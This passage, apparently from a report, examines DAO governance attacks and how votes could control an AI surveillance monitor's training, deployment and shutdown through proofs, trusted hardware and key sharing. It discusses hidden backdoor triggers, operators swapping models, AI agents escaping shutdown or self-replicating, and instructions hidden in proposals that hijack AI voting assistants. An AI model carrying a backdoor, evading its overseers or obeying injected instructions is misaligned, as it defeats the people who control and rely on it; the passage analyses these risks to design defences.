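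Even then, the agency could not install a dishonest version just by buying seats, because the proposers and the Triumvirate would still have to cooperate. But with 17 seats it could cancel any repair. Concentrated stake makes this a practical concern, and the plan's designers were still discussing how to choose the 16 largest validators fairly when one key might represent a cluster of them, according to TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input*.

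TAO Daily also describes a three-phase rollout. The new system would first run alongside the existing sudo key. Developers would then add elections for the Triumvirate's seats, and finally a vote would disable the key. The August plan contains no such elections and describes the three seats as appointed. If the final vote follows that plan's procedure, two of the three Triumvirate members must approve the proposal before it reaches the reviewers, so the key holders would have to agree to give up their keys.

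## How representative the attacks are, and what defences achieved

Beanstalk, Ronin and BonkDAO became well known because each lost a large sum. DAOs that run without trouble get little coverage, so the famous cases can't show how often governance fails. Estimating that rate requires a fuller list of attacks and some idea of how many DAOs escaped them.

### What is on the list of 28 incidents

Feichtinger and colleagues searched papers, audits, news articles, blog posts and tweets, and asked experts. By 2024 they had found 28 incidents on four blockchains and sorted the incidents by method.

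| Category | What the attacker does | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery | Pays for votes without acquiring the tokens | 4 |
| Token control | Buys or borrows tokens, or already holds them | 14 |
| Human-computer interaction | Exploits voters' habits or the websites they use | 9 |
| Code and protocol | Exploits a fault in the DAO's contracts or in a connected protocol | 9 |

The counts add up to 36 because eight incidents combined methods. At Synthetify, for example, the attacker both bought tokens and hid his proposal among decoys.

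Not every incident was an attempt to take over a DAO. Tally's bug, which recorded votes the wrong way round, was apparently an accident. At Mango Markets, a trading platform on Solana, the attacker drained the treasury in October 2022 by manipulating a token's price. He approached the DAO only afterwards, offering to return most of the money if members covered the platform's bad debt and took no legal action. They refused, though a later deal recovered part of the money.

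Pahari and colleagues reviewed the same 28 incidents and counted 16 that different governance rules would have prevented. In ten of these the attacker acquired tokens, and in six the attacker exploited a bug in the governance contract. They attributed the other 12 to flaws elsewhere in a protocol, to members' carelessness, or to bribery, which they think no governance rules can eliminate.

Other attacks are missing from the list. The published count predates the 2026 takeovers at Token of Power, BonkDAO and Term. It also includes only incidents that somebody noticed and wrote about. Feichtinger and colleagues ask readers of their online version to report missing incidents. Nobody had publicly reported the 69 malicious proposals that Cai and colleagues found. Weaknesses that a team repairs before an attack are even less likely to appear. Risy DAO, for example, updated its governance after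 Cai and colleagues told it about a problem.

Calculating an attack rate from a list of incidents also requires knowing how many DAOs there are. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) cites a survey of 3,348 DAOs, and 28 incidents would be less than 1% of that number. But many DAOs have little worth stealing, so the rate among DAOs worth attacking is probably much higher, and nobody has measured it.

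Audits of DAOs concentrate on code. Feichtinger and colleagues found few audits that reported critical flaws, but those that reported none also concentrated on code. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a DAO could withstand someone who buys votes.

### How few people decide

Attackers need fewer votes to win when other members don't vote. In the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured at the end of March 2024, holders of only 5% of all tokens voted on average. Where members had to delegate their tokens before voting, 34% of the delegated tokens were used to vote. Turnout ranged from 81% of delegated tokens at Ampleforth to about 1% at Pooh.

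In three of the DAOs, a single delegate held more than half of the delegated votes. In six, at least one address held more tokens than all members combined had delegated, so its owner could have taken a majority by delegating those tokens to themselves.

Newer studies had similar results. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries, using data from September 2025. Of these, 36 required holders to register their tokens before voting, and in 32 of the 36, less than half of the eligible tokens were registered. About 19% of all tokens could be used to vote at Uniswap and at Compound, and 4% at the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives blockchain addresses readable names. The DAO invented for the surveillance monitor, with 20% of its tokens delegated, is therefore at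 best typical of a large DAO.

*Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) found that it took 16 delegates to control half of the delegated votes at Uniswap and 13 at Compound, almost the same as in 2024. At ENS it took only one, where Feichtinger and colleagues had counted 17. Pahari and colleagues found that ENS had allowed tokens from its own treasury to be registered for voting, which may explain the drop. If so, the drop reflects how the DAO used its own tokens rather than an outsider buying control.

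Members can withdraw their votes from a delegate who performs badly, but they seldom do. On Cardano, a blockchain whose token holders choose representatives, the ten largest representatives held 48.7% of the active voting power, according to *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026). Over eleven months, 94% of delegators never changed their choice, even when their representative had stopped voting. An agency that won over a popular delegate of the monitor's DAO could probably count on that delegate's votes for a long time.

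*Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of many more DAOs. In one study of 342, voters who each cast more than 5% of the votes on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power. Average participation was 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% at listed companies. In another study, project insiders had enough votes on average to decide matters alone in about 66 of 872 DAOs (7.54%).

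Concentrated voting power can also protect a DAO, since an outside buyer has to outvote the large holders, but it doesn't help if the attacker is one of them.

### Why the largest DAOs have kept their treasuries

Supporters of token voting can fairly reply that lists of attacks overrepresent failures. Uniswap's token holders have governed it since 2020 without losing the treasury to a hostile vote, and several other large DAOs have similar records.

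Better rules don't explain it in Uniswap's case. Pahari and colleagues name Uniswap among seven DAOs with all the weaknesses that the Golden Boys exploited at Compound: anyone can buy votes on the market, a late vote can decide the result before others react, and nobody has veto power.

Uniswap's size explains more. At the October 2026 price of about $7.60, buying the 192 million UNI that could vote in September 2025 would cost $1.5 billion. Buying only the 40 million needed for a quorum would cost about $300 million, compared with $4.4 million at BonkDAO. Because the treasury held 371 million UNI, by the earlier formula a buyer of all 192 million would still profit on paper unless the price fell by more than 66%.

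But an attacker would struggle to find enough tokens. In 2024 the trading pools that Feichtinger and colleagues checked held UNI equal to only 1.6% of the delegated votes. That figure excludes ordinary exchanges, where the Golden Boys bought most of their tokens, so the supply available to buy was larger. Still, buying that many would take a long time and drive up the price, and other holders would probably notice.

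Small and neglected DAOs lack this protection, and Feichtinger and colleagues found that smaller ones tend to be more at risk. Indexed Finance had only about $92,000 left when the first attacker arrived, according to Binance News' *Indexed Finance's Crypto Treasury Narrowly Escapes Governance Token Attack* (2023). The defenders won the vote by a margin of tokens worth about $90. Laurence Day, a former contributor who rallied the voters, alleged that the person who tipped him off had first tried to blackmail the attacker for 40% of the proceeds. Binance News said such attacks were becoming more common because failed projects leave money behind under rules that nobody can change.

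Size does not guarantee a DAO's safety, since Compound lost its vote and kept its money only by negotiating. The monitor's hypothetical DAO would have trouble growing as large as Uniswap. Its delegated votes would cost $20 million, about a seventy-fifth as much as Uniswap's, and its token would give investors little reason to bid the price up.

Restraint seems to have protected some DAOs too. In 2024, Ampleforth's treasury, excluding its own token, was worth five times as much as all the delegated tokens, and three delegates held most of the votes and could have split the money among themselves. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no case of delegates doing this in any DAO. Large holders may fear prosecution, care about their reputation or believe in the project. An intelligence agency acting through anonymous wallets has less reason to fear prosecution or damage to its reputation.

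The clean records are also shorter than they look. Suppose ten large DAOs have each run for five years without losing a treasury, which makes 50 DAO-years. If each faces the same independent risk $p$ every year, the chance of seeing no loss is $(1-p)^{50}$. That chance stays above 5% as long as

$$p < 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

A combined 50 years without capture across ten DAOs is compatible with a capture risk of almost 6% a year, which would compound to a 70% chance over 20 years. The true risk could be far lower, but this record can't establish that, particularly if somebody picked the DAOs because they had survived.

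### Whether vetoes stopped attacks

Pahari and colleagues make the strongest statistical case for human intervention. Of the ten attacks in which someone acquired tokens, five failed, and they report that in all five a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. They describe a vetoer in only one of the successful attacks, at Yuan Finance, and that vetoer did not act. If nobody could veto in the other four, then five of the six attacks on DAOs with a vetoer failed, and all four attacks on DAOs without one succeeded.

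| | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could veto | 5 | 1 |
| Nobody could veto | 0 | 4 |

If vetoes made no difference, the chance that all five failures would fall among the six DAOs with a veto is

$$\binom{6}{5} \Big/ \binom{10}{5} = \frac{6}{252} \approx 0.024$$

That is hard to reconcile with Indexed Finance, where two attacks failed although nobody held a veto. Voters defeated one attacker and the community bargained with the other. If those two are counted, only three of the five failures had a vetoer, and the chance of a pattern at least that strong rises to 66 in 252, or about one in four. Ten cases are too few to settle the matter.

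The case of Venus, another lending protocol, is clearer. A majority of the votes backed a proposal to take control of the treasury, and the vetoer cancelled it. Voters had failed to stop the attack, so the veto evidently saved the money. But it also overrode the majority, as a vetoer trying to capture the DAO would do.

In other cases, a warning was enough, as at Reserve earlier in 2026. In August, Binance reported that its monitoring had picked up a proposal aimed at a DAO's treasury of about $1.2 million, less than 48 hours before it could take effect. Crowdfund Insider's *Binance Security Team Intervenes to Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* reports that Binance urged the project's team to gather votes against the proposal and asked other exchanges to suspend deposits of the token, to make it harder for a thief to sell. Members then voted the proposal down.

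Outsiders can't check this account because it comes from Binance itself, which did not name the project. If it is accurate, the exchange acted partly as a guardian, though it had no formal role in the DAO. A DAO can't rely on such help, because Binance has no obligation to watch for attacks or to side with the members. In 2020 it helped Justin Sun take over Steem with its customers' tokens. Suspending deposits also wouldn't protect the surveillance monitor, since an agency that corrupts the model has no stolen tokens to sell.

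### What each defence costs

The defences work against different attackers, and most of them give someone new power.

| Defence | What it stops | What it costs | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelock | Decisions that take effect before anyone reacts | Slower repairs | Whoever can cancel during the delay |
| Higher quorum | Cheap majorities when few people vote | Honest proposals fail | Large holders |
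| Guardian's veto | Hostile proposals that the guardian recognizes | Wrongful vetoes | The guardian |
| Emergency council | Damage already under way | Interrupted service | The council |
| Lido's dual governance | Decisions that depositors reject | Possible deadlock | Depositors |
| Quadratic voting | Large holders who use one address | Easier attacks with many addresses | Owners of many addresses |
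| Conviction voting | Sudden purchases | Slow decisions | Patient holders |
| One person, one vote | Purchases of tokens | Identity checks | Whoever verifies identity |

Timelocks take little effort to add, yet nine of the 24 DAOs with automatic execution in Pahari and colleagues' sample had none. The others delayed execution by one to three days. At Term Finance, nobody could cancel a proposal during the delay. BlockSec (2026) lists this as a weakness, along with the near absence of voters.

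Raising the quorum is difficult when holders of only 5% of the tokens normally vote. Aave, a large lending protocol, also requires votes in favour to exceed votes against by 80,000, which is 0.5% of its tokens. At Compound, 0.5% would have been 50,000 votes. The Golden Boys' third proposal won by slightly fewer than that, so the same rule would have defeated it. But they would probably have bought a few thousand more tokens if they had known about the rule, so a required margin of this size deters only attackers who are already near the limit of what they can buy.

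Guardians also need to be checked. Wonderland, another DAO, discovered that its treasury manager was a convicted criminal who had hidden his identity. SuperRare, a DAO for digital art, elects the signers who carry out its decisions and makes candidates prove who they are, so that it can prosecute a dishonest signer. The same arrangement would suit the monitor, provided that the signers are also independent of one another, unlike Ronin's key holders.

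Emergency councils can stop damage faster than a vote can, and they may not need broad powers to do it. Elem and Talmon compared responses to 705 exploits. Narrow interventions, such as freezing one account or switching off one feature, contained losses at least as often as halting a whole protocol or network, and were slightly faster at the median. Few of the exploits were hostile votes, but the results still suggest that the monitor's council should be able to suspend a single new version while the previous one keeps running, but not to switch off the service.

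Emergency powers tend to last. Elem and Talmon point to Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its general state of emergency since 1948, partly because other laws depend on it. They also cite a scan of 166 blockchains that found 16 with working functions for freezing funds and another 19 that could add them with minor changes. One of their examples is World Liberty Financial, a crypto project associated with the Trump family, which blacklisted tokens worth $107 million belonging to Justin Sun. The power to freeze funds can also give control over elections, as Sun had found at Steem, where his frozen stake could not be used to vote.

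Lido's dual governance spreads the power to object more widely. People who have deposited ether through Lido can delay a decision they oppose by locking up their claims, whether or not they own its governance token. No other defence in the table directly gives a say to the people who would be harmed. The equivalent for the monitor would be a public veto. But depositors can prove what they stand to lose by locking it up, whereas people under surveillance have nothing to lock up and often don't know that anyone has searched their records.

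Some DAOs let a dissatisfied minority leave with its share of the treasury, as a large group did at Nouns, a DAO that sells digital art. Feichtinger and colleagues note that this may not be possible where a DAO governs more than a treasury. A surveillance monitor, for example, can't be divided among members who leave.

### Counting people or time instead of tokens

Quadratic voting is meant to weaken large holders by giving an address votes equal to the square root of its tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes, only ten times as many as someone with 100 tokens. But blockchains count addresses, and a holder who divides $t$ tokens equally among $k$ addresses gets

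$$k\sqrt{\frac{t}{k}} = \sqrt{kt}$$

votes, which grows with every address he adds. With one token in each, he has $t$ votes, as many as under ordinary token voting. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) takes its title from this collapse, which affects other formulas that give large holders proportionally fewer votes.

Quadratic voting would make the invented DAO cheaper to attack than ordinary voting if one person could vote from many addresses. Suppose again that 20,000 people hold 1,000 delegated tokens each. Under quadratic voting each has about 31.6 votes, for a total of about 632,000. An attacker who puts one token in each address needs just over 632,000 tokens, which would cost about $632,000 plus transaction fees. Under ordinary voting the attack would cost $20 million. Honest holders could split their tokens too, but most would not bother. Quadratic voting therefore needs a reliable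 way to tell people apart.

With such a method, a DAO could also give each person one vote. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, has added a "citizens' house" that votes this way alongside a house of token holders. Someone who buys enough tokens can win control of only the token holders' house. If major decisions needed both houses, the buyer would also have to win over the citizens, or whoever decides who counts as a citizen. Relying on someone to decide that could be a serious weakness for the monitor. If citizens proved their identity with passports, the state whose agencies the monitor watches would issue the documents needed to vote, and intelligence agencies know how to create false identities.

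A DAO can also keep votes off the market by making them non-transferable. DXdao did this, and its largest voter held about 5% of the votes, according to Pahari and colleagues. An attacker would have to earn votes, rent them or bribe voters, and the main question becomes who hands out the votes.

Conviction voting, which Balietti and colleagues list among newer designs, gives a vote more weight the longer its tokens stay behind a proposal. Like weighted snapshots, it stops buyers who need to win quickly. It also slows urgent repairs, so the monitor would need a separate emergency procedure, which an attacker would then target, as happened at Beanstalk.

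### Who ends up in charge

Defence has usually meant giving some control back to a small group. In 33 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, someone other than the voters could stop a proposal. In half of the 48, votes don't take effect automatically. Members vote on a website called Snapshot, and a trusted party, nearly always a multisig, then decides whether to carry out the result. Much of the documentation behind these figures dates from 2024, so some of the rules may have changed.

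Attacks pushed several other projects in the same direction. Beanstalk and Indexed Finance handed control to multisigs, Compound appointed its vetoer, and Pahari and colleagues cite other DAOs that appointed a vetoer after an attack or in anticipation of one. Voting on a website has a democratic advantage because it is free. Uniswap holds a free poll before each binding vote, and more people take part in the polls than in the binding votes, although they cast fewer votes in total.

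How much this matters depends on what the group can do alone. Compound's vetoer can block a proposal but can't spend the treasury, whereas Beanstalk's signers can upgrade the whole protocol.

Abracadabra, a protocol that once held over $6 billion, shows what can happen when the people who carry out decisions also interpret the vote. In late September 2026 its managers proposed closing it and paying holders of its stablecoin about four cents on the dollar. Critics called this "treasury looting", and the vote fell short of its quorum of 3 billion SPELL (the protocol's governance token). Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*, reports that the managers put the plan to a second vote in October with a quorum of 300 million SPELL, worth about $26,000.

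They changed the quorum because only about 1 billion SPELL existed by then, too few to meet the old one, and because former team members who no longer answered held the keys needed to correct it on Snapshot. But the proposal that set the new quorum could pass only under that quorum. Two addresses voted: the proposal's author cast 100 million votes, most of them from tokens bought with money from a wallet labelled as the protocol's treasury, and that wallet cast the other 296 million.

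The proposal met the reduced quorum only because the treasury wallet's votes were counted. The managers treated it as approved, but Snapshot still applied the old quorum and displayed it as rejected. A company's treasury shares carry no votes, and Pahari and colleagues argue that a DAO's treasury tokens shouldn't either.

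## What a vote can enforce over an AI's training, updates and operators

Abracadabra's managers could act on a disputed vote because carrying out decisions was their job. People who vote on an AI system also depend on someone to carry out their decisions at every step. When a DAO votes to change a smart contract, the blockchain can make the change without anyone's help. Allen and colleagues write that "this link" between a vote and its execution "is broken" for AI models, which run outside the blockchain.

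### One approved update, step by step

Suppose the invented DAO approves a proposal for version 4 of the surveillance monitor. The proposal lists 50,000 past searches that judges have labelled lawful or unlawful. Developers must fine-tune the model on them, which means training the existing model further on a small, chosen set of examples, and operators then have a week to replace version 3. The blockchain records that the proposal passed, but the training and replacement happen on ordinary computers, where several people could ignore the vote.

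| Step | Who could ignore the vote | What could reveal or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The staff who collect the examples, by swapping or relabelling some | Hashes of the approved files |
| Training run | The developers, by adding examples or changing settings | A proof of training, or a repeat of the run by another team |
| Weights | The developers, by submitting a file from a different run | A proof that links the file to the approved run |
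| Deployment | The operators, by keeping version 3 or loading something else | Trusted hardware, or proofs of which model answered |
| Daily operation | The operators and agencies, by withholding logs or alerts | Separate records kept by courts and phone companies |

Allen and colleagues think that members could not usefully review the enormous data sets used for a large model's initial training, and that its internal design is too technical for a vote. They see more value in votes on fine-tuning data, the values a model should follow and the results it must achieve before release. Approving version 4 was therefore a reasonable decision for members to vote on, but they still need to know whether anyone followed it.

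### Deposits that a developer can forfeit

Allen and colleagues suggest enforcing such decisions through what blockchain projects call slashing. The developers would put a deposit into a smart contract, which would confiscate it unless they proved that they had trained the model as the members decided.

A developer who cares only about money will cheat if

$$G > q \times D$$

where $G$ is the payment for cheating, $D$ is the deposit and $q$ is the chance that the contract receives evidence of it. With a $20 million deposit and a one-in-ten chance of discovery, a bribe of just over $2 million is enough. An agency could also promise to replace the whole deposit, which would cost it no more than buying a majority of the invented DAO's delegated votes.

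Larger deposits also put honest developers at risk. If a vote decides whether they complied, a hostile majority could threaten to take their deposits unless they train a dishonest version of the AI. The contract should therefore act only on evidence it can check itself.

Contracts can check some long computations by settling disputes over the result. Arbitrum and Optimism already do this for simple transactions. One party publishes a result, and for a limited time anyone else can put up a deposit and claim a different one. Each side has recorded the state of its computer after every step. The contract compares the two states at the halfway point. If they match, the disagreement lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. It keeps halving the disputed section until one step is left, then runs that step itself and penalizes whoever was wrong. A trillion steps take about 40 rounds,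 because $2^{40}$ is about 1.1 trillion.

This method works poorly for AI computations because graphics processors round their numbers and may add them in a different order each time, so two computers can run the same computation correctly and get slightly different results. Allen and colleagues describe two systems that address this: Verde fixes the order of the additions, and TAO accepts differences within measured limits. With either system, somebody still has to repeat the computation to notice an error. To check the monitor, that person would need access to the weights and the police logs.

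### Proving how a model was trained

A proof of training is cryptographic evidence that running a given procedure on given data produced a given set of weights. It would remove the need for a challenger. A zero-knowledge proof provides this evidence without revealing the data or the weights, so token holders could verify training on police logs they cannot legally see.

Proving each training step takes a long time. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step on VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every step of a large language model's training with current techniques.

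Proving a small update takes much less computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. Proving each step took about 17 to 31 seconds, depending on the size of the add-on. Proving a 10,000-step run would therefore take 47 to 87 hours. A laptop checked the final proof in under a fifth of a second.

Version 4 could plausibly come with such a proof. The proof would confirm that the developers trained it on the 50,000 approved files, but not that the judges' labels were right.

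In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer proves a model's test score rather than how it was trained. The developer first publishes a commitment to the finished weights, which works like a hash and prevents a later swap. The auditor chooses the test questions only after that, so the developer can't train the model to pass them. The developer then proves what score the committed weights achieve without revealing the weights. The proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, although that time covers only the operations the researchers measured.

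With this method, a parliamentary committee could get a reliable score on searches it chooses. A hidden trigger, such as the eight-character code imagined earlier, would still go undetected unless the committee happened to test it.

Recording the training data on a blockchain can't replace these proofs, because the record doesn't connect the data to the weights. Allen and colleagues go further and say that randomness in training makes it infeasible, even in principle, to check weights against the process that produced them. That seems too strong, since they also describe methods for repeating a run exactly, though developers have to plan for this before the run starts.

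### Proving which model answered

Even if the developers train version 4 honestly, the operators might load different weights. A proof of inference shows that the approved weights produced a given answer from a given input.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at two universities and the company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. FlashProve processed about 110 tokens a second on a single high-end graphics processor. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo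 de IA escribió* (2026).

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for smaller models and longer texts. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. The operator commits to every intermediate value of the model's computation, and the user checks a few at random. The paper compares this method with zkLLM, an older system that proves the whole computation.

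| | zkLLM | Random checks | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | 400 billion |
| Time to prove | 388 seconds | About 6 milliseconds | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens |
| Size of proof | 0.18 MB | 3.4 MB | 141 MB | 19 MB |
| Time to check | 2.4 seconds | 12 milliseconds | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |

The tests used different hardware and texts, so small differences between the times mean little. The random checks are fast because they prove less. Allen and colleagues say the checks work against an operator who substitutes another model, for example to save money, but that protecting against one who invents the intermediate values is still an open problem. An intelligence agency could have the resources to try inventing those values, which is harder than substituting a model.

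Complete proofs may already be affordable for the monitor. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so proving a million verdicts a year would cost $64,000. But Sable's proofs leak information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model. Sable therefore suits a monitor with public weights.

FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but it used 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as ordinary software needs to run the model. An operator could save money by proving a random 1% of verdicts, which would roughly double the monitor's running costs. If the operator used a dishonest model for 300 verdicts, the chance that the sample would miss them all is

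$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

But an agency that needs only one false verdict would escape detection 99 times out of 100. A judge could reduce that risk by later demanding a proof for any suspicious search, if the operator had to keep the original input.

Infobae reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens and works only with a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token. The length limit might be tolerable for verdicts, which could be a single word, but long case files would not fit.

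The whole-number arithmetic is a bigger obstacle. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that researchers compared 192 answers from ordinary software with the whole-number model's choices, and none matched at every token. An honest operator running the usual software would therefore have failed an exact check. The monitor would have to use the whole-number version all the time, which may reduce its accuracy. Sable's version of one model agreed with the original on the next token only 86.3% of the time, but for two newer models, scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic fell by less than two percentage points.

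Solberg also notes that FlashProve accepts a shortened answer as valid, so an operator could cut off an alert before it named the agency responsible. Solberg works for MoonMath.ai, which built the competing system, but both projects have published their code, so others can test the claim. Anthropic has not announced any plan to use FlashProve in its commercial Claude services, according to Ticong.

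A proof of inference doesn't cover logs that never reached the model. Some of these omissions could be found without new technology. Phone companies could count the records they hand to each agency, and an auditor could compare those totals with the monitor's. This wouldn't help with camera archives that the police own and search themselves.

### Trusted hardware and divided keys

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) avoid most of the computing overhead of proofs. When a program starts, the hardware computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone with the approved program's hash can check this attestation remotely. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA has extended TEEs to graphics processors, hiding a model's weights and users' data from the computer's owner while the model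 runs.

A federation could use this hardware to control who runs the monitor:

1. The nine institutions encrypt version 4's weights and divide the key among themselves so that any five can rebuild it.
2. An operator starts the approved program in a TEE and sends the attestation to the members.
3. Each member that accepts the attestation sends its share of the key, encrypted so that only that TEE can read it.
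4. Once the TEE has five shares, it rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights internally.

The shares in the first step can be points on a curve:

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4$$

Here $s$ is the key, the other coefficients are random, and member $i$ receives $f(i)$. The calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime. Five points determine the curve and therefore $s$, but four points are compatible with every possible key.

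This lets an institution enforce its refusal. An operator couldn't start version 4 without key shares from five members, and if the members destroyed their shares for version 3, no operator could start it again. A TEE should not retain the key after it shuts down, so the members would have to approve every restart. That gives them continuing control, but the monitor would stay off after a power cut if five of them were unreachable.

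The developers are a weak point because they have the weights before they are encrypted, and could keep a copy unless the training also took place inside a TEE. The TEE's manufacturer is another, since all nine members would rely on its signature. If a government forced the manufacturer to vouch for a fake TEE, five honest members could unknowingly send their shares to an agency.

People with physical access can also attack the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two such attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both use a small device placed between a computer's memory and its slot. TEEs encrypt the same data at the same memory address identically each time, which can let attackers extract secrets. Only a change to the processor can fix this weakness.

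*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centres are safer because an attacker must install the device by hand. That safeguard is unreliable for the monitor, because the guards might answer to the government whose agencies it watches. Designers often exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), NVIDIA's protection does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a way to attest properties of large generative models, does not cover physical attacks or attempts to shut the service down.

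### Copied weights and seized data centres

None of these methods can recall copied weights. Confiscating a deposit costs the developer money but does not delete the copy. A thief can run the model without producing proofs. Encryption makes theft harder, but a thief who has the decrypted file can run it on any suitable computer.

A copy wouldn't give an agency control of the official monitor, but the agency could privately test different descriptions of its planned searches on the copy until it found ones the monitor would accept. This is also a reason not to publish the weights, although publication would let the monitor's defenders run it elsewhere.

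Whoever seizes a data centre controls its power and network cables, regardless of any vote. If the TEEs withstand attack, the occupiers can't read the weights or forge the monitor's verdicts, but they can turn the monitor off. Servers in another country could take over the monitoring only if the agencies kept sending them logs.

The law could give agencies a reason to cooperate. If courts refused evidence from any search that lacked a proven verdict from the approved version of the monitor, an agency that cut off the monitor would lose prosecutions. This would do little about searches meant for blackmail or political intelligence, because the agency never intends to mention them in court.

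### Experiments in collective control

Nobody can yet enforce a vote over a large model's training, so groups that want a say depend on the developer's consent. Several experiments have tested ways for people to decide together how a model should behave.

Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which Anthropic took part, comes closest to a vote over training. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, and a model uses them to judge answers during training. Here, members of the public proposed the principles and voted on them. The researchers trained one model on the resulting list and compared it with a model trained on standard principles. Allen and colleagues report that the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias. The vote affected the model's weights only because the developer agreed to train on the result.

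OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave grants to teams that tried other methods of collective decision-making. The teams found that public opinion shifted often, that participation was biased, and that views on divisive subjects were hard to combine.

The shifts in opinion would be a particular problem for the surveillance monitor. After a terrorist attack, a majority might vote to let police search without warrants, and a system meant to protect people's rights would have to resist that. The monitor would be safer if it took its definition of a lawful search from legislation and court rulings, and members decided only whether a new version applies them correctly.

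Inclusive.AI, a project in OpenAI's programme, borrowed directly from DAOs. It worked with underserved groups and examined how token distribution and voting rules affected outcomes and people's sense of fairness. But Allen and colleagues note that it used DAO methods mainly for voting and did not meaningfully explore automatic enforcement.

They describe no case in which a group's decision bound a developer. They attribute the lack of adoption partly to how little a company gains by giving up control of its models. Even companies that adopted unusual structures to protect the public interest have come under pressure from large investors and suppliers of computing power.

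### When nobody can stop the system

If a DAO managed to put an AI beyond any one party's control, the DAO might also lose the power to correct the AI. Allen and colleagues call AI agents that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents". An agent might become unstoppable by escaping from its operator, or somebody might build it to be unstoppable. Money held on a blockchain could pay for its servers, and if the agent ran on decentralized infrastructure, no single party would have the authority or ability to intervene.

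The risk of an AI copying itself beyond its operators' control is still largely in the future. The survey cites experiments in which existing models copied themselves on the same machine. In other tests, models could rent servers and write programs that spread, but they could not complete the whole process of self-replication on outside infrastructure, partly because they struggled with identity checks. Even if an agent has a crypto wallet, an administrator can still switch off the server it runs on.

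The monitor's designers might create the problem deliberately. To protect it from a hostile government, they could spread it over operators in 20 countries and have a contract pay the operators automatically. If a fault in version 4 then made it name innocent officers in its alerts, or reveal investigations that are still secret, the harm would continue for the nine days that a correction takes in the invented DAO.

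An agency could abuse the obvious remedy, an emergency stop. If any three of the nine institutions can pause the monitor, the agency needs to influence only three to stop it. Automatic stops are no safer. Allen and colleagues suggest circuit breakers that suspend an AI agent when it behaves unusually, but an agency could trigger one by sending thousands of strange logs.

How much a pause helps the agency depends on what the monitor does. If it reviews searches after they happen, and the logs are preserved, it can work through the backlog when it restarts, so a three-day pause only delays the review by three days. But if the monitor is supposed to warn parliament of a coup, a three-day pause may give the plotters enough time to carry it out.

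The rules could therefore end a pause after 72 hours unless five members renewed it, and ban a second pause for the same fault. Members might prefer to restore version 3 during the pause to keep the service running. But an agency that had learned to fool version 3 could then report a false fault in version 4 to bring version 3 back.

No arrangement fully removes this conflict, because people who can act fast enough to stop a dangerous fault can also act before others find out whether the fault was real. For a monitor that only writes reports, a wrongful stop probably does more harm than a few days of faulty alerts, so the stop power should be narrow and brief. An AI that could block searches or lock accounts by itself would need a much stronger stop power.

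### AI systems as voters, delegates and persuaders

One of the main weaknesses of DAOs is that most members don't vote. A personal AI assistant could address this by reading every proposal, comparing the code with its description and voting as its owner would want. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that autonomous agents have begun to take part in blockchain governance. The paper found isolated studies of the subject but no unified account of the security risks.

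Suppose the owners of 40 million idle tokens in the invented DAO let assistants vote on their behalf. Active votes would rise from 20 million to 60 million. An attacker who now needs just over 20 million tokens to outvote everyone would need more than 50 million, because some of those tokens would have to come from active voters.

That calculation assumes that the assistants vote independently. If one company's model cast all 40 million of their votes, it would outvote the other 20 million. An agency that controlled the model would then need no tokens. The agency could capture the model in any of the ways that work against the monitor.

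Using assistants from several companies would help less than it seems. Allen and colleagues point out that different models tend to fail in similar ways, and prompts that defeat one model's safeguards often work on others. An attacker could hide instructions in a proposal's text, and assistants from four companies might all follow them.

Owners might not notice, because people seldom replace a human delegate who performs badly and would probably check on software even less often. Balietti and colleagues warn that AI decisions are often opaque and can't be attributed to an accountable person. Selling votes puts a human delegate's reputation at risk, and an assistant faces no comparable loss.

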